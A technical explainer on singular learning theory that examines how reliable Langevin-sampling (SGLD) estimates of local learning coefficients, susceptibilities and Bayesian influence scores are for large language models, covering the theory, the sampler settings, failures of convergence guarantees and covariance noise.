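# How reliable are Langevin-sampling estimates of learning coefficients, susceptibilities and Bayesian influence in large language models?

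## What is estimated, and how Langevin sampling estimates it

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics that deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same predictions. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory, defining its central quantity, the learning coefficient, in 2001 and setting out the theory in a 2009 book. More recently, a small group of researchers has used it to study how complex a particular trained network is, which of its parts respond to which kinds of data, and which training examples influenced a given behaviour.

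Answering each of those questions means computing an average or a covariance over parameter settings near those of the trained network. Nobody can compute these exactly for a network with billions of parameters, so researchers estimate them with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). This method, which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh published in 2011, amounts to gradient descent with random noise added at every step. How reliable the estimates are for large language models is still an open question.

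*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Edmund Lau, Zach Furman, George Wang, Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei, 2023) adapted Watanabe's learning coefficient to single trained networks. Much of the later work comes from Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation that initially focused on singular learning theory. A newer nonprofit, Resolution, drew its founding team from Timaeus and the Alignment Team of the UK's AI Security Institute. Murfet is credited on a Timaeus primer from May 2026 and a Resolution paper from that September. The two organisations are largely one group, so a check of one's work by the other is not fully independent.

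The group wants these estimates to see how training data builds structure inside a network, and then to shape it. Resolution describes the theory as a possible source of "knobs" for training, with other research needed to decide how to set them. A job advertisement from Timaeus lists more immediate uses, including detecting backdoors and measuring how easily someone could reverse safety fine-tuning. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, describes research that tracks the estimated coefficient during training, where it jumps at certain moments as the network seems to acquire new internal structure. So far this research has mostly been on fairly small networks.

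### A probability distribution around the trained weights

A network's weights are a list of $d$ numbers, written $w$. Training lowers the loss $L_n(w)$, the average over $n$ training examples of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. In a language model, the correct answer is the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next in the text. Training stops at the weights $w^*$.

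A Bayesian statistician assigns a probability to every setting. Since $e^{-nL_n(w)}$ is the probability that the network with weights $w$ gives to the whole set of correct answers, the posterior distribution is proportional to that quantity times a prior, which expresses what one believed about the weights beforehand. For a large network this distribution may spread over many separate regions of low loss, most of which have nothing to do with the network at hand. Lau and colleagues therefore worked with a modified version, the localized tempered posterior:

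$$p(w) \;\propto\; \exp\left(-n\beta\, L_n(w) \;-\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

The inverse temperature $n\beta$ sets how strongly the distribution penalises extra loss. At $n\beta = 300$, parameters whose loss is 0.01 above that of $w^*$ have about a twentieth of the probability density at $w^*$, ignoring the second term. The localization strength $\gamma$ sets how strongly that second, Gaussian term pulls samples back towards $w^*$. This pull replaces a hard boundary around the neighbourhood.

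Ordinary training doesn't draw weights from this distribution. *Math for AI safety* notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not directly apply to stochastic gradient descent. Here the posterior is used after training to study how the loss behaves near the trained weights.

### Flat directions and the local learning coefficient

Suppose a network has two weights and multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$. If the right overall factor is 6, every pair on the curve $ab=6$ is a perfect solution, such as $a=2, b=3$. Moving along that curve changes the weights without changing the predictions. Real networks have many such flat directions, as well as directions in which the loss rises far more slowly than a parabola.

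A statistical model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. A model that fails either condition is singular. The Fisher information matrix measures, to second order, how fast the predictions change in each weight direction. The usual approximation of the posterior, a Gaussian around the best weights, requires inverting this matrix. A singular model has weight settings where the inverse doesn't exist.

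The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures the geometry without using that inverse. The weight settings near $w^*$ whose loss exceeds the loss at $w^*$ by less than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ fill some volume $V(\varepsilon)$. The LLC is the exponent at which $V(\varepsilon)$ shrinks as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

Suppose a model has a single weight $u$. If the excess loss is $u^2$, it stays within the tolerance $\varepsilon$ for $u$ between $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The width of this interval scales as $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. If the excess loss is $u^4$, the width scales as $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. Making the tolerance 10,000 times smaller therefore shrinks the interval by a factor of 100 for $u^2$ and 10 for $u^4$. If the loss does not depend on $u$, the width is the same at every tolerance and the LLC is 0.

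With more weights, Lau and colleagues give the general law as

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ a constant, and $m$ a whole number called the multiplicity, often 1, which adds only a slowly varying factor. For $u^2+v^2$ the coefficient is 1, half for each weight, and a regular model with $d$ weights has $d/2$ in the same way. For $u^2v^4$ it is 1/4, because the flattest part of the landscape dominates the volume. A lower coefficient therefore means a more degenerate solution and, in this particular sense, a simpler one. In units of information, $\lambda$ is roughly the number of extra bits needed to pin down the weights when the permitted error halves.

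The steepness of a valley doesn't affect the LLC under this definition, so $u^2$ and $100u^2$ both give 1/2. Lau and colleagues also prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged, which isn't true of flatness measures built on second derivatives. Their proof depends on the limit $\varepsilon \to 0$. The volume at a fixed tolerance can change with the coordinates, which matters for sampling because a sampler always works at some finite distance from the minimum.

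### From a volume to an average loss

The estimator avoids measuring volumes directly in a billion dimensions by using a link between the volume law and the average loss of weights drawn from the posterior. We leave out the Gaussian pull for now, take the multiplicity to be 1, and write $t$ for $n\beta$ and $\Delta(w)$ for the excess loss $L(w)-L(w^*)$.

1. The total weight of the distribution is $Z(t)=\int e^{-t\Delta(w)}\,dw$. If $V(\varepsilon)$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, then $Z(t)$ is proportional to $t^{-\lambda}$.
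2. The average excess loss is $-\frac{d}{dt}\log Z(t)$, which equals $\lambda/t$.
3. Multiplying the average excess loss by $t$ leaves $\lambda$.

Hence the estimator. Sample a number of weight settings, called draws, compute the loss at each of them, and write $\bar L$ for the mean of those losses:

$$\hat\lambda \;=\; n\beta\,\bigl(\bar L - L_n(w^*)\bigr)$$

Lau and colleagues derive the same formula from the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the total posterior weight near $w^*$. Its leading terms for large $n$ are $nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n$. Watanabe showed in 2013 that the average of $nL_n(w)$ at inverse temperature $\beta = 1/\log n$ has the same leading terms, and Lau and colleagues use that value of $\beta$.

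With a million training examples, the multiplier $n/\log n$ is about 72,000, so an average loss only 0.001 above the loss at the starting point gives an LLC of 72. An error of 0.001 in either loss also shifts the estimate by 72.

### Susceptibilities and influence scores are covariances

The LLC describes one network on one data distribution, whereas a susceptibility measures how fast the posterior average of an observable $\phi(w)$ changes as the training data shift. An observable is any number that depends on the weights, such as the loss on a benchmark. The name comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material magnetises in an applied field. Here the posterior over weights corresponds to the material, and a small shift in the training data corresponds to the field.

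Answering this requires no second training or sampling run. Each training example $i$ gets a weight $\rho_i$, normally 1, that multiplies its loss $\ell_i$. The posterior is then proportional to $e^{-E(w)}$, where $E(w)=\beta\sum_j\rho_j\ell_j(w)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2$. Angle brackets stand for posterior averages.

1. By definition $\langle\phi\rangle = N/Z$, with $N=\int\phi\,e^{-E}dw$ and $Z=\int e^{-E}dw$.
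2. Differentiating with respect to $\rho_i$ brings down a factor $-\beta\ell_i$ in each integral, so $\partial N/\partial\rho_i=-\beta Z\langle\phi\,\ell_i\rangle$ and $\partial Z/\partial\rho_i=-\beta Z\langle\ell_i\rangle$.
3. The quotient rule gives $\partial\langle\phi\rangle/\partial\rho_i=-\beta\left(\langle\phi\,\ell_i\rangle-\langle\phi\rangle\langle\ell_i\rangle\right)=-\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\ell_i)$.

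*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes the mechanism as a reweighting of the draws. Adding weight to an example makes draws with a high loss on that example less probable and the others more probable. If the observable tends to be high in those high-loss draws, its average falls.

Five invented draws are enough for a worked case. The observable is the loss on one test example.

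| Draw | Training-example loss | Deviation from mean | Test loss | Deviation from mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 2.0 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.9 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Mean | 1.1 | | 2.1 | | 0.018 |

The covariance is 0.018. At $\beta=1$, raising the training example's weight by 10 per cent would therefore lower the average test loss by about 0.0018. The two losses rise and fall together, so learning the training example better also helps with the test example. Covariances estimated from few draws are sensitive to individual draws. Without the third draw, the covariance of the remaining four is 0.010, a little over half as large.

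Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, call the derivative the Bayesian influence function (BIF). It is the covariance in the table multiplied by $-\beta$. Because a few examples with wildly varying losses can dominate the scores, they also use a normalized form, the correlation between the two losses, which is 0.9 in the table. Older influence functions address the same question about training data by inverting the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In a neural network, the Hessian generally has no inverse and is too large to compute.

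A susceptibility differs from a BIF mainly in that it keeps the total amount of data fixed. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) mix a fraction $h$ of new data into the original distribution, differentiate the average of $\phi$ with respect to $h$, and divide by $n\beta$. The result is $-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\,L'-L)$, where $L'$ is the loss on the new data and $L$ is the loss on the original data. For a single example it becomes $-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\,\ell_i-L)$. $L$ is subtracted because giving one example more weight means giving all the others slightly less.

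In *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (2026), Elliott and Murfet treat susceptibilities and the BIF as cases of one definition with different observables. The BIF uses the losses on individual examples. Baker and colleagues chose an observable that records how the overall loss changes when only one component of the network is allowed to vary, such as an attention head, which passes information between positions in the text. After subtracting the average over tokens, they read a negative susceptibility as a sign that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive one as a sign that it works against that prediction. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), the observable is instead always the loss on some dataset.

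With many observables and many training examples, the susceptibilities form a matrix. A procedure called patterning inverts this matrix to find the reweighting of the data that should produce a chosen change, then retrains the model on the reweighted data.

### The update rule

SGLD supplies the draws. The computation starts at $w^*$ and repeats one step thousands of times, each time with a fresh minibatch of $m$ training examples whose average loss is $L_m$:

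$$w_{t+1} \;=\; w_t \;-\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w_t) \;-\; \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\gamma\,(w_t-w^*) \;+\; \sqrt{\epsilon}\;\eta_t$$

The first correction moves the weights downhill on the minibatch loss, with a strength proportional to $n\beta$. The second pulls them back towards the trained weights, more strongly the further they have moved. The last adds independent noise to each weight, drawn from a standard normal distribution ($\eta_t$) and scaled by $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. This noise keeps the weights from settling at a minimum, and for small enough steps and long enough runs, the values they take follow the localized tempered posterior.

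The gradient comes from a minibatch, so it has random error, which the formula does not correct for. This error adds variance proportional to $\epsilon^2$ to each step, while the deliberate noise adds variance proportional to $\epsilon$, so the deliberate noise dominates at small step sizes. One step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training, which is why the method is feasible for large models.

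### Settings that change the target

Some settings change the distribution being sampled, so two researchers who choose them differently are estimating different quantities, even if both sample perfectly. Kreer and colleagues say they lack a rigorous understanding of how to choose the inverse temperature and the localization strength, and note that both are part of the posterior's definition.

Raising $n\beta$ keeps the draws closer to the minimum. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes a trade-off for the LLC, in which the bias falls as $1/\log n\beta$ but the chain moves less and the estimate gets noisier. If $n\beta$ is too small, the chain may cross into a different basin, and the estimate is no longer local.

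For a loss of $u^2$, the estimator's exact value under the localized posterior is $n\beta/(2n\beta+\gamma)$. With no pull ($\gamma=0$) this is 1/2, the correct value, and with $\gamma=2n\beta$ it is 1/4. Lau and colleagues recommend a small $\gamma$, between 1 and 10, because an overly strong pull dominates the gradient. If the pull is too weak, the chain can drift to a point with lower loss than $w^*$, making the LLC estimate negative.

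Wang and colleagues sampled a model with nine billion parameters at $n\beta=300$ and $\gamma=50{,}000$. At these settings, the pull toward the trained weights outweighs the loss in every direction where the loss has a second derivative below about 167 ($\gamma/n\beta$). In those directions, the draws are nearly an isotropic Gaussian, and the covariance between two losses is, to first order, the dot product of their gradients divided by $\gamma$.

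Researchers also choose which weights the sampler can change. Fixing every weight outside one attention head at its trained value gives an estimate for that head alone. Kreer and colleagues note that a BIF can also be computed over a subset of the weights.

### Settings that change how well the chain reaches the target

Lau and colleagues single out the step size $\epsilon$ as the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain doesn't spread out fully in the time available and the LLC comes out too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or the computation breaks down altogether. As a check they borrow an acceptance rate from an older, exact form of Langevin sampling and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. (Their paper swaps the two directions of adjustment. A low acceptance rate calls for a smaller step.)

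Each sampling run, called a chain, starts at the lowest point of its neighbourhood, so the loss of its early draws is too low and researchers discard them as burn-in. Lau and colleagues keep only draws from after the loss has stopped rising, and warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. The length of burn-in depends on the other settings. In a direction where the loss has second derivative $a$, each step removes a fraction $\frac{\epsilon}{2}(n\beta a+\gamma)$ of the displacement, so a step size ten times smaller requires about ten times as many steps. Larger models tend to need smaller steps. Lau and colleagues reduced $\epsilon$ from $5\times10^{-7}$ for networks of about a thousand weights to $2\times10^{-8}$ for networks of about 100 million, and raised the number of steps from 10,000 to 50,000.

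Preconditioning gives each weight its own step size. The usual RMSProp version keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides $\epsilon$ by the square root of that average plus a small constant. Weights with large gradients therefore take shorter steps than weights with small ones. Wang and colleagues use this version with a constant of 0.1, so no weight's step size can exceed $10\epsilon$. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes a similar sampler for LLC estimates in reinforcement learning.

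Sampling settings vary considerably between studies, for example between Lau and colleagues' largest deep linear networks (matrix multiplications with no nonlinearity between them) and Wang and colleagues' language model.

| Setting | Deep linear networks, about 100 million weights | Gemma 2 9B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | LLC | Susceptibilities |
| Step size $\epsilon$ | $2\times10^{-8}$ | $1\times10^{-7}$ |
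| Inverse temperature $n\beta$ | about 72,000 ($n/\log n$) | 300 |
| Localization $\gamma$ | 1 | 50,000 |
| Minibatch size | 500 | 16 |
| Steps per chain | 50,000 | 3,000 |
| Draws used | last 10 per cent of the chain | 100 from each of 4 chains, 30 steps apart |
| Preconditioning | none | RMSProp |

The rule $n/\log n$ would give about 6,600 for the 74,508 training pairs in the Gemma experiment, about twenty times the value used. Using a smaller value is not in itself a mistake, because susceptibilities are defined at any temperature, but it means that good results in the left-hand column apply only loosely to the right-hand column. The experiment also uses the same 400 draws to estimate a covariance for every training pair.

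### Repeatability, accuracy and ranking

Three different properties go by the name of reliability, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

Repeatability means that separate runs agree. To test it, a researcher runs several chains with different random seeds or minibatches and compares the estimates. This is the easiest property to test because it requires only computing time. However, every chain starts at the same $w^*$, so if all of them stop before the loss has levelled off, their LLC estimates can agree closely and still be much too low.

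An estimate is accurate if it is close to the true value. Checking this requires knowing that value, and no one has an exact LLC for a large language model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that SGLD-based estimation has no theoretical guarantee that the sampler converges, and that convergence is hard to measure without a known coefficient for comparison.

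Even a perfectly estimated covariance, such as a susceptibility, predicts only how a posterior average responds to a small change in the data. Users often care about how a retrained network would behave, and using the covariance to predict that also assumes that stochastic gradient descent finds the solutions the Bayesian posterior favours. *Patterning* (2026) acknowledges this assumption in a footnote.

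Ranking means that the estimates are in the right order, even if their values are wrong. Lau and colleagues rely on ranking for an image classifier whose true LLC is unknown. They compare estimates between versions of the network that differ in one training setting, using the same sampler throughout. If three networks have true coefficients of 100, 110 and 200, estimates of 50, 55 and 100 are half the true values but rank the networks correctly. Estimates of 108, 104 and 200 are all within 10 per cent of the true values but put the first two networks in the wrong order. For choosing which training examples to add or remove, the right order may be enough. Patterning also depends on the relative sizes and signs of the matrix entries, because it inverts the matrix.

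## What the mathematics guarantees and where it stops

The LLC estimator rests on a theorem that Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, proved for singular models in general (the journal version came out in 2013). It concerns inverse temperatures of the form $\beta=\beta_0/\log n$, where $\beta_0$ is any fixed positive number. Let $w_0$ be the weights with the lowest population loss, meaning the average loss over the whole data distribution rather than over the $n$ examples at hand. For large $n$, the posterior average of the total loss is

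$$\mathbb{E}[nL_n(w)] = nL_n(w_0) + \frac{\lambda}{\beta} + U_n\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2\beta}} + O_p(1)$$

$U_n$ is a random number that depends on which examples the dataset happens to contain and averages to zero over datasets. $O_p(1)$ stands for a remainder that stays bounded as $n$ grows. Subtracting $nL_n(w_0)$ and multiplying by $\beta$ gives the value of the estimator:

$$\hat\lambda = \lambda + U_n\sqrt{\frac{\lambda\beta}{2}} + O_p(\beta)$$

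Both error terms vanish as $n$ grows, so the estimator is asymptotically unbiased, but they vanish very slowly because $\beta$ shrinks only as $1/\log n$. If the true coefficient is 100, $\beta_0=1$ and the model can represent the true distribution exactly, Watanabe's bound on $U_n$ limits the standard deviation of the random term to at most 1.9 with a million examples and 1.3 with a trillion.

The remainder is the bigger worry. It stays bounded as the data grow, but the bound depends on the model, and nobody knows how large it is for a network with billions of weights.

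The freedom to choose $\beta_0$ also guarantees less than it seems to. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, note that researchers often use temperatures other than $1/\log n$ because the sampler behaves better there, and justify this by the theorem's free choice of $\beta_0$. But for a single dataset, every positive $\beta$ equals $\beta_0/\log n$ for some $\beta_0$. Their own experiments on Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, use $n\beta=10$. With a million examples, that would mean $\beta_0\approx0.00014$. The theorem covers this value in the limit of infinite data, but it doesn't show how far the estimate is from that limit at a million examples.

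### The conditions, and which of them a language model breaks

| Condition | A language-model checkpoint sampled by SGLD |
|---|---|
| The centre minimises the population loss in its neighbourhood | Probably broken |
| The set of allowed weights is compact (closed and bounded) | Broken: the Gaussian pull has no edge |
| The log-likelihood is analytic in the weights (equal to its own power series) | Holds for smooth activation functions, fails for ReLU |
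| Near the minimum, the mean log-likelihood ratio is at least a fixed multiple of its mean square | Unknown |
| The average runs over the exact posterior | Broken: SGLD gives approximate draws from a finite chain |
| $n$ is large enough for the limit to apply | Unknown |

The condition on the log-likelihood ratio compares the best weights with nearby weights. Watanabe notes that it holds if the model is regular or can represent the true distribution exactly, and that it can fail otherwise. Transformers are singular and do not reproduce the distribution of human text exactly, so the condition is not guaranteed for them.

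The proof depends on compactness because, inside a bounded region, weights far from the minimum contribute a vanishing share of the posterior. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) use the same Gaussian pull as Lau and colleagues and acknowledge that it puts their experiments outside the theorem's setting.

The formula also uses the loss at $w_0$, which is unknown, so researchers substitute the loss at the trained weights. If training used the same examples, the trained weights fit them better than $w_0$ does, and this baseline is too low. Watanabe warns against the substitution in singular models. The gap in total loss stays bounded as $n$ grows, but he puts it at much more than $d/2$. The estimator multiplies the gap by $\beta$, so the estimate is too high by an amount that shrinks only as $1/\log n$. Lau and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to using the data twice but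 saw no harm from it in their experiments.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends Watanabe's results to a posterior over policies in reinforcement learning, but requires one more condition.

### Why convergence proofs for Langevin sampling do not apply

SGLD is supposed to approximate exact sampling from the posterior. In continuous time, under mild assumptions, a particle that drifts downhill while random noise shakes it ends up distributed according to the posterior. But a computer has to take finite steps, which can overshoot.

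For the loss $u^4/4$, the gradient is $u^3$, so without the noise and the pull, one step multiplies $u$ by $1-\frac{\epsilon}{2}n\beta\,u^2$. When $u^2$ exceeds $4/(\epsilon n\beta)$, this factor is below $-1$, and the step crosses the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. Each later step overshoots by more, so the chain diverges. For a quadratic loss with curvature (second derivative) $\mu$, the factor is $1-\frac{\epsilon}{2}n\beta\mu$ at every point, so one small enough step size is safe everywhere.

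A 2011 theorem by Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden, which Hitchcock and Hoogland cite, generalises this by showing that the discretised algorithm diverges if the gradient grows faster than linearly. The existing proofs that SGLD converges exclude such cases by assumption. Many require a global Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the gradient can change anywhere in weight space. Others limit the gradient's growth with a different but nearly equivalent condition.

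Deep linear networks provably violate these assumptions. The output of a network with $N$ layers is a product of $N$ weight matrices, and so a polynomial of degree $N$ in the weights. The squared error then has degree $2N$ and its gradient degree $2N-1$, which is linear only for a single layer. Adding a Gaussian pull doesn't help, because its gradient is only linear. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no such proof for transformers, but they judge the assumptions unlikely to hold.

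In the one-dimensional example, with $n\beta=636$ and a step size of $10^{-7}$, the dangerous region begins at about $u=250$, while weights in trained networks are usually far smaller than 1. A chain of a few thousand steps has practically no chance of reaching that region, but a proof about infinitely long chains has to account for it. This plausibly explains why short chains behave well, but it isn't a proof, and in a deep network the loss can steepen much closer to the trained weights.

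Several samplers come close to the known learning coefficients of deep linear networks, but Hitchcock and Hoogland call explaining the success of local sampling an open theoretical problem. They write that convergence might be provable on a compact region, but their chains are not confined to one. They would most like to understand a chain's "effective support", the region it covers in practice.

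Even where SGLD converges, it converges to a slightly wrong distribution if the step size stays fixed. Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*, attribute this bias to finite step sizes and minibatch gradient noise. Exact averages require step sizes that shrink towards zero, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The SGLD recipe of Lau and colleagues keeps the step size constant.

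### The estimate for a quadratic loss at finite temperature

Even with a perfect sampler, the estimate depends on the settings, as it did for the loss $u^2$. The same calculation works for any quadratic loss. We write $a$ for $n\beta$ and consider one direction with loss $\mu u^2/2$.

1. The localized posterior is proportional to $e^{-(a\mu+\gamma)u^2/2}$, a Gaussian with variance $1/(a\mu+\gamma)$.
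2. The average loss is therefore $\mu/\bigl(2(a\mu+\gamma)\bigr)$.
3. Multiplying by $a$ and adding up all directions gives

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{a\mu_i}{a\mu_i+\gamma}$$

Every direction with positive curvature, however small, adds 1/2 to the true LLC. With $a=636$ and $\gamma=100$, a direction of curvature 1 adds 0.432 to the estimate and a direction of curvature 0.01 adds 0.030.

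*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the same formula in different notation and identifies it with half the effective number of well-determined parameters, which David MacKay introduced in 1992. The formula depends on $\gamma$ and $a$ only through their ratio. A direction with curvature $\gamma/a$, here 0.157, contributes exactly 1/4. The contribution approaches 1/2 for much steeper directions and 0 for much flatter ones.

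In a large model, the flat directions can still dominate the estimate because there are so many of them. A hypothetical network with a million directions of curvature 1 and 999 million of curvature 0.001 would have a true LLC of 500 million. The formula gives 3.6 million, and 88 per cent of that comes from the nearly flat directions. Halving $\gamma$ raises the estimate to 6.7 million, even though the network is unchanged.

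The settings can distort some models' estimates more than others and so change their order. A network with ten directions of curvature 1 has an LLC of 5, and one with a hundred directions of curvature 0.01 has an LLC of 50. At the settings above, their estimates are 4.3 and 3.0. The sampler in this example makes no error, so longer chains would not correct the order.

If every curvature lies far below $\gamma/a$, the formula reduces to $\frac{a}{2\gamma}$ times the sum of the curvatures. The estimate is then an ordinary measure of sharpness. It no longer counts directions and, unlike the true LLC, it changes when the weights are rescaled.

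Real losses are not quadratic far from the minimum. Ji and colleagues note that the estimate approaches the true LLC as $a$ grows, provided that the volume law holds in the region where the draws fall. This condition is hard to meet in practice. In Pythia-1B, a smaller model from the same family, they report that draws under standard localization move each weight by several times its own size.

### Centres that are not minima

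The formula assumed that the trained weights are at the minimum of the loss. Suppose instead that they are at $u=0$ and the minimum is at $u=b$, so the loss is $(u-b)^2/2$.

1. The posterior balances the loss against the pull. It is a Gaussian with mean $ab/(a+\gamma)$ and variance $1/(a+\gamma)$.
2. Its average loss is $\frac12\left[\frac{1}{a+\gamma}+\frac{\gamma^2b^2}{(a+\gamma)^2}\right]$, while the loss at the trained weights is $b^2/2$.
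3. Subtracting and multiplying by $a$ gives

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{a}{2}\left[\frac{1}{a+\gamma} - b^2\,\frac{a(a+2\gamma)}{(a+\gamma)^2}\right]$$

The estimate turns negative when $b^2$ exceeds $(a+\gamma)/\bigl(a(a+2\gamma)\bigr)$. With $a=636$ and $\gamma=100$, this happens at $b\approx0.037$, about one standard deviation of the draws. The loss at the trained weights is then only 0.0007 above its minimum in that direction. At $b=0.1$ the estimate is $-2.7$, while the true LLC is 0.5.

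A volume exponent can't be negative, so a negative estimate is clearly wrong. A positive estimate can also be wrong when the trained weights sit above the valley floor, and that error is harder to notice. Every estimate equals $a$ times the excess loss of the draws above the valley floor, minus $a$ times the height of the trained weights above that floor. If a checkpoint moves from $b=0.03$ to $b=0$ during training, its estimate rises from 0.15 to 0.43. A reader of the curve could mistake that rise for growing complexity, although the shape of the valley hasn't changed.

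Most language-model checkpoints are probably not at a local minimum of the population loss. Chen and Murfet don't expect the weights of a trained language model to be at one, and they find it surprising that LLC estimation works for such models at all.

Watanabe's paper offers a partial remedy by proving that the difference between the average total losses at two inverse temperatures, divided by $1/\beta_1-1/\beta_2$, also converges to $\lambda$. This estimate does not depend on the loss at the trained weights. In the example with $b=0.1$, combining $a=636$ and $a=1{,}272$ gives 0.48 instead of $-2.7$. The Gaussian pull still distorts the estimate when the centre is farther off. At $b=0.3$, the same method gives 1.15, more than twice the true value.

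Ji and colleagues instead use a loss that measures how far the altered model's predictions diverge from the trained model's, rather than how well either predicts the data. This divergence is zero at the trained weights and can't go below zero, so the checkpoint is an exact minimum by construction and no estimate can be negative. But the estimate then measures something different, namely how tightly the model's current predictions, including the wrong ones, constrain its weights.

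### Temperature as a resolution dial

Chen and Murfet offer the main defence of estimates at finite temperature and away from a minimum. They argue that such an estimate describes the true geometry of a simplified data distribution.

They arrange the probability of each continuation given each context in a large matrix and split it, by singular value decomposition, into patterns that they call modes. In their sample of text, one strong mode pairs openings such as "Additionally" and "Similarly" with a comma, and another pairs "in order" and "in response" with "to". Dropping the weak modes leaves an *effective* distribution with the dominant patterns and without the fine detail. They then compare two SGLD chains with identical injected noise, one using gradients from the real distribution and one using gradients from the effective distribution. With a constant step size, and leaving out terms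 that can be made arbitrarily small, the two LLC estimates differ by less than

$$n\beta\left(\frac{Q\,A}{\gamma/n\beta - M} + 2B\right)$$

$A$ and $B$ bound how much the dropped modes affect the gradient and the loss in the region the chains visit. In that region, $Q$ is the steepest slope of the loss and $M$ is its largest curvature.

The bound grows with $n\beta$. To keep it equally tight at a higher inverse temperature, $A$ and $B$ have to be smaller, so fewer modes can be dropped. As $n\beta$ rises, rarer word pairs therefore begin to affect the estimate. On this account, a checkpoint that isn't a minimum of the real loss may still be close to a minimum of the simplified loss, which contains only what the model has learned. Chen and Murfet present this as more reasonable than the alternative but say they don't completely resolve the point.

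The theorem supports this reading only if $n\beta M<\gamma$. At the Pythia-6.9B settings, $n\beta=10$ and $\gamma=300$, so every curvature must stay below 30. Chen and Murfet found no curvature measurements for large transformers. The closest available measurement was for an image network with 270,000 parameters, whose largest curvature was about 150. They suggest that halving $n\beta$ and doubling $\gamma$ would raise the limit to 120, but the condition would be unrealistic if the curvature of large transformers were orders of magnitude higher.

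A worse problem is that, for a quadratic loss, the theorem applies only at settings where the estimate is less than half the true LLC. If $n\beta M<\gamma$, then $a\mu<\gamma$ in every direction, so by the quadratic formula no direction contributes more than 1/4. Under this condition, the two estimates agree because the Gaussian pull outweighs the data in every direction.

The theorem also compares two estimates with each other, not with the actual learning coefficient of the effective distribution. Even where it holds, a further argument is needed to get from "the sampler doesn't distinguish the two distributions" to "the estimate describes the geometry of the simplified one". Chen and Murfet argue that it is plausible that $A$ and $B$ are small, but they measure neither. With $Q=10$ and $M=20$ at the Pythia settings, the bound is $10A+20B$, so guaranteeing agreement to within 1 would require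 $A$ and $B$ to both be roughly 0.03.

The size of an estimate at $n\beta=10$ is also limited. A model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8 per token. If the loss is a per-token average, an estimate of 108 or more would require draws that predict worse than uniform guessing. This small range makes the estimate a very coarse measure for a model with billions of weights.

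The looser idea, that temperature sets a resolution, holds up better against these objections than the theorem does. In the quadratic formula, raising $n\beta$ at fixed $\gamma$ lowers the curvature at which a direction begins to count, so temperature does set a resolution. But it is a resolution in curvature, and it depends on $\gamma$ as much as on temperature. Whether it corresponds to patterns in the data is an empirical question, and Chen and Murfet write that studies of transformers had not yet looked closely at the effect of varying $\beta$. Until someone has, a finite-temperature estimate is best read as describing the landscape at one scale, comparable only with estimates made at the same $n\beta$ and $\gamma$.

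### Sampling error in a covariance

Susceptibilities and influence scores escape part of this trouble, since they are defined at any temperature. Their weakness is that covariances are noisy.

If two losses are roughly Gaussian and uncorrelated under the posterior, with standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$, the product of their deviations from the mean has standard deviation $\sigma_x\sigma_y$. Averaging over $N$ independent draws reduces this to $\sigma_x\sigma_y/\sqrt N$, so the estimated correlation has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.14 with fifty draws. A strong correlation has a much smaller error, about $(1-r^2)/\sqrt N$ for a true correlation $r$, which is 0.03 at $r=0.9$ with fifty draws. Halving the error takes four times as many draws, and reaching an error of 0.01 for uncorrelated losses takes ten thousand.

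Attribution usually involves ranking many weakly related examples. If 10,000 training examples have no influence on a test example and a researcher estimates each correlation from fifty independent draws, the 100 highest estimates will be about 0.33 or more by chance alone.

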